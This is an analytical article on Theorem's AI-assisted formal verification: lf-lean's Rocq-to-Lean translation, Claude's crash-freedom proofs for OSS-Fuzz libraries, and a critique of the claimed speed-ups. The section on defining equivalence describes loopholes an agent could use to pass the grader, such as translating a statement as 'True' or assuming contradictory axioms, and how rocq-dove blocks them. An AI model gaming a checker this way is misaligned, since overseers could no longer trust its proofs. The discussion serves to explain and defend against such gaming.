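The company's demonstration concerned top-K sampling. A language model scores every possible next word, and top-K sampling keeps the *K* best and picks among them. Anthropic used an approximate version, which may miss some of the *K* but must never drop the likeliest word. For any list of scores *x*, then:

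likeliest(*x*) ∈ topK(*x*)

Anthropic's code sometimes broke this rule, and Theorem's post walks through how the new technique would have caught the bug.

Anthropic had already disclosed the bug, and Theorem's title claims only that the tests would have caught it. VentureBeat later wrote that the method had identified a bug that slipped past Anthropic's testing, which wrongly suggests that Theorem discovered it. Theorem sensibly guarded against hindsight by generating the tests from a general specification of top-K sampling, without using the code that reproduces the bug. But its engineers knew which routine was faulty. A team without that knowledge would have to put the same effort into every routine it ships, and the demonstration gives little idea of how much work that would take.

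The newsletter writer who is friends with the founders praised the work in *July October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* and estimated that property-based tests give four-fifths of a proof's value for a fifth of the effort. The estimate is a rule of thumb, but it explains why a verification company would start with tests.

### How lf-lean defines a correct translation

Theorem's next result came in January 2026, when Gross released Lean versions of 1,276 statements from the Rocq textbook *Logical Foundations*, with proofs that they were equivalent to the originals (Gross, 2026, *Autotranslation of Logical Foundations from Rocq to Lean*). A page on Theorem's site that another user linked to in the discussion still had an earlier name, SFBench, in its address, presumably after *Software Foundations*, the series that includes the textbook. The full account followed in February under the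 name lf-lean. The team translated the theorem statements but not the textbook's proofs.

The work ran on a system called rocq-dove, which Theorem describes in five steps:

1. rocq-dove reads the Rocq source and generates the specification, a theorem stating that the translation is equivalent to the source.
2. An AI agent writes a translation in Lean.
3. An existing tool converts the Lean back into Rocq, because both sides of the theorem have to be in the same language.
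4. The agent writes a Rocq proof that the source and the converted version are equivalent.
5. A grader checks that the proof is valid, that it proves the specified theorem and that it adds no unsupported assumptions. If the check fails, the agent tries again.

The difficult part was defining "equivalent". For types of data, the usual definition is isomorphism. Two types *A* and *B* are isomorphic if there are functions *to* and *from* between them that undo each other:

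from(to(*a*)) = *a* and to(from(*b*)) = *b*

A value *a* then matches a value *b* if to(*a*) = *b*. This works for numbers and lists but not for logical statements. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as the same, so any two true statements count as isomorphic. An agent could translate "my C++ compiler is correct" as "True" and prove the two equivalent. rocq-dove therefore also requires the parts of the two statements to correspond, so that 1 = 1 can't be translated as 2 = 2.

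The grader also blocks a loophole that arises when the source assumes that the real numbers exist and obey the usual rules, without constructing them. An agent could define the real numbers in Lean as an empty set and still assume the rules. The definition and the rules contradict each other, and from a contradiction the agent can prove anything, including that all its translations are correct.

Both loopholes illustrate the objection that a proof is only as good as its specification. Under a plausible definition of equivalence, worthless translations would have been accepted, each with a valid proof. However, Gross warned that the stricter definition pushes models towards copying the structure of the Rocq code instead of writing natural Lean, which he called a "very big" caveat to using the system on other projects.

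### What the AI did alone

More than 90% of the textbook's statements depend on at least one earlier statement, and the most connected one depends on 61. Theorem found that when a model tried to translate a statement together with everything it depended on, success became about three times rarer with each additional dependency, and no attempt with more than nine dependencies succeeded. The team therefore gave the agents earlier statements already translated and proved, so that each task covered only the new statement.

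With that arrangement, agents running a mixture of leading AI models completed 1,237 of the 1,276 statements without help. Six very hard statements blocked the other 33. People solved those six by hand in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest.

The agents wrote about 7 million lines of Rocq proofs and 1.5 million lines of Lean along the way. The published collection has about 60,000 lines of Lean and includes several translations of many statements. Theorem estimates that one translation of each statement would come to 25,000 lines of Lean and 215,000 lines of proof.

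### Is 350 the right number?

Theorem's claim of a 350-fold speed-up compares those 15 hours with an estimated 2.75 person-years of human work: three months for the translation and two and a half years for the proofs. The estimate for the proofs relies on the median rate from its survey of past projects, 2,558 lines per person-year. The result depends heavily on which lines go into the calculation:

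| Lines counted | Number | Person-years at the median rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq source | 6,000 | 2.3 |
| Lean translation | 25,000 | 9.8 |
| Equivalence proofs | 215,000 | 84 |

Theorem says that it got 2.5 years by applying the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, but that calculation gives 84 years. The mistake is probably in the wording rather than the estimate. The survey measured how many lines of working code a team could verify in a year, including the time spent on proofs, so the rate should be applied to the size of the program. Using the source code gives 2.3 years, close to Theorem's figure. The Lean translation is a less suitable measure because the models padded it, partly by rewriting standard definitions that they could have reused. As an estimate of human labour, 2.75 years is reasonable and may be low.

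The 15 hours are a bigger problem. They cover only the six statements that people solved by hand, and leave out the time spent building rocq-dove, writing the software that runs the agents and extracting the problems from the textbook. Theorem gives no figure for that work. If it took *T* person-years, and every later book of the same size also needed 15 hours (about 0.0075 of a working year), then the speed-up over *n* books would be:

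2.75*n* / (*T* + 0.0075*n*)

For this one book, three person-months of preparation would reduce the speed-up to about 11, and a full person-year would reduce it to less than 3. As the number of books, *n*, grows, the speed-up approaches 367, but with one person-year of preparation, Theorem would need to translate about 133 such books to reach half that figure. So 350 is roughly the speed-up on an additional project once the tools exist. That is the relevant number for the company's argument about scaling, but lf-lean as a whole was not 350 times faster.

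### Does a beginners' textbook count?

When the post reached Hacker News in March 2026, a commenter called ngruhn asked whether the result was impressive at all. *Logical Foundations* is an introductory tutorial, and ngruhn thought the project looked like using AI to port a tutorial's test suite to another programming language and finding that the tests still passed. Other readers replied that the achievement was the process rather than the translated theorems, and that the same approach might one day bring large verified projects such as seL4 and CompCert into a single proof system.

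The work is stronger than the comparison with a test suite suggests, because a proof of equivalence covers every case. Theorem also anticipated part of the criticism. It acknowledges that textbook problems aren't real software engineering, but argues that a book that progresses from simple definitions to heavily connected ones is a natural place to start measuring. It also accepts that the models had probably seen the textbook in training, but argues that proving a translation correct is a different task from proving the original theorem. That reply is fair, because the book doesn't contain the equivalence proofs, and a model that had memorised it would still have to produce them.

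The doubt about difficulty is harder to answer, because the statements average fewer than five lines of source each. Theorem itself rated 93% of the shortest ones easy, but those with about 17 or more new lines were mostly hard, and none with 20 or more was easy. Many ordinary functions are longer than 20 lines. Flocq, a Rocq library about computer arithmetic, would be a better test, and Gross said in January that the team was looking at translating it.

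Theorem also concluded that verified software engineering was advancing faster than expected. It had placed lf-lean on a graph by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and measures their progress by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can complete. The evidence was thin. Theorem had only three earlier verification benchmarks for comparison, it chose their hardest problems partly by its own judgement, and the apparent acceleration came from adding lf-lean. The conclusion looks better in hindsight, because eight months later Theorem was helping to verify software that people use.

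### Proofs about 123 libraries

The work with Anthropic started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously runs fuzz tests on open-source libraries. A fuzz test feeds generated inputs to a small program that calls part of a library, and watches for crashes. The team turned these tests into theorems. For each program, the theorem states that for every input *x* smaller than 64 megabytes:

run(program, *x*) exits normally

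"Normally" here means without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions (checks that programmers write into their own code). Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks and covered 239 of these test programs across 123 libraries. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts it at a billion, perhaps counting discarded drafts.

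The theorems are about compiled code, the instructions a processor runs, rather than the C code programmers write. This makes each proof longer, but nobody has to trust the compiler or write a formal description of C. The team used RISC-V, a relatively simple instruction set.

Theorem's part is hard to separate from Anthropic's. Anthropic presents the work as a collaboration, and both founders are among the post's fifteen authors. Like lf-lean, the project uses Rocq and applies one definition of correctness to a whole class of programs, so Theorem probably helped shape the approach. Claude produced the proofs. Theorem raised money partly to train its own verification models, but both of its large proof projects relied on models from other companies.

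Trying to prove that programs don't crash also uncovered crashes. If some input crashes a program, no such proof exists, and the point where the attempt fails can help locate the fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years. Maintainers can check a bug directly, so these fixes are useful even to someone who distrusts the proofs.

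Two parts of the project addressed more than crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it matches a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, leaving about 850 disagreements, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. These tests compared the formal account with the real CPython, which the proof could not do.

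### What the proofs leave out

The guarantee applies to a model of a computer in which each program runs as a single thread, with all its library code built in and a fixed amount of memory. OpenNET lists faults involving several threads, libraries loaded at run time and hardware errors among the remaining risks. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof can apply only to the repaired program. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for programs it could not prove. The figure of 239 therefore includes only the successful attempts.

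The largest gap is between RISC-V and the computers people own. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes the team as acknowledging that most users run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different standard C library called glibc. Leip reports that the routine that checks whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the RISC-V setup, while the x86 version his team had to verify has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Zellic, a security firm, began its own x86 project in September 2026 and has so far published proofs about small examples.

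The RISC-V proofs still give x86 users some indirect assurance. Both versions come from the same source code, and a mistake in that code that lets an input overrun memory would usually have made the RISC-V proof fail. This assurance doesn't cover compiler errors, glibc's hand-optimised routines or code that behaves differently on different processors.

Keles credits Anthropic and Theorem with stating their limitations openly, but says the part people must trust is "still huge" because it includes formal models of the processor and Linux. He also wants people to name the properties that were verified instead of calling software "formally verified". That advice suits this project well, because not crashing is a modest property to verify.

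Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) verified only one library, the one behind the messaging app Signal, but proved much more about it. For example, it proved that an attacker who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. The proofs cover unmodified code for ARM processors and run to 6.5 million lines of Lean. They depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust.

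### How close is 10,000 times faster?

Huge Magazine wrote that Theorem had yet to deliver its slogan of 10,000 times faster verification in production, and none of the three results achieves that speedup. Fractional proof decomposition speeds up testing rather than proof, by an amount that depends on how rare the bug is. The lf-lean speedup is 350 times on the favourable count. It would be about 11,000 times if human provers needed 84 years, but the 84-year estimate applies the survey's rate to the wrong lines.

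Only a crude estimate of the speed-up is possible for the work with Anthropic. OpenNET's example program has 18,000 instructions. If that is typical, and a line of source code compiles to about five instructions, the 239 programs contain about 860,000 lines. Verifying them at the historical median rate would take about 336 person-years. If all fifteen authors worked full time for four weeks, the project took about 1.2 person-years, a speed-up of roughly 280 times. The true figure could be higher if some of them worked part-time. It could also be much lower, because the programs share much of their code and the older projects in the survey generally proved stronger properties than the absence of crashes. For a speed-up of 10,000 times, the fifteen authors would have had to finish the project in about 67 hours of combined work.
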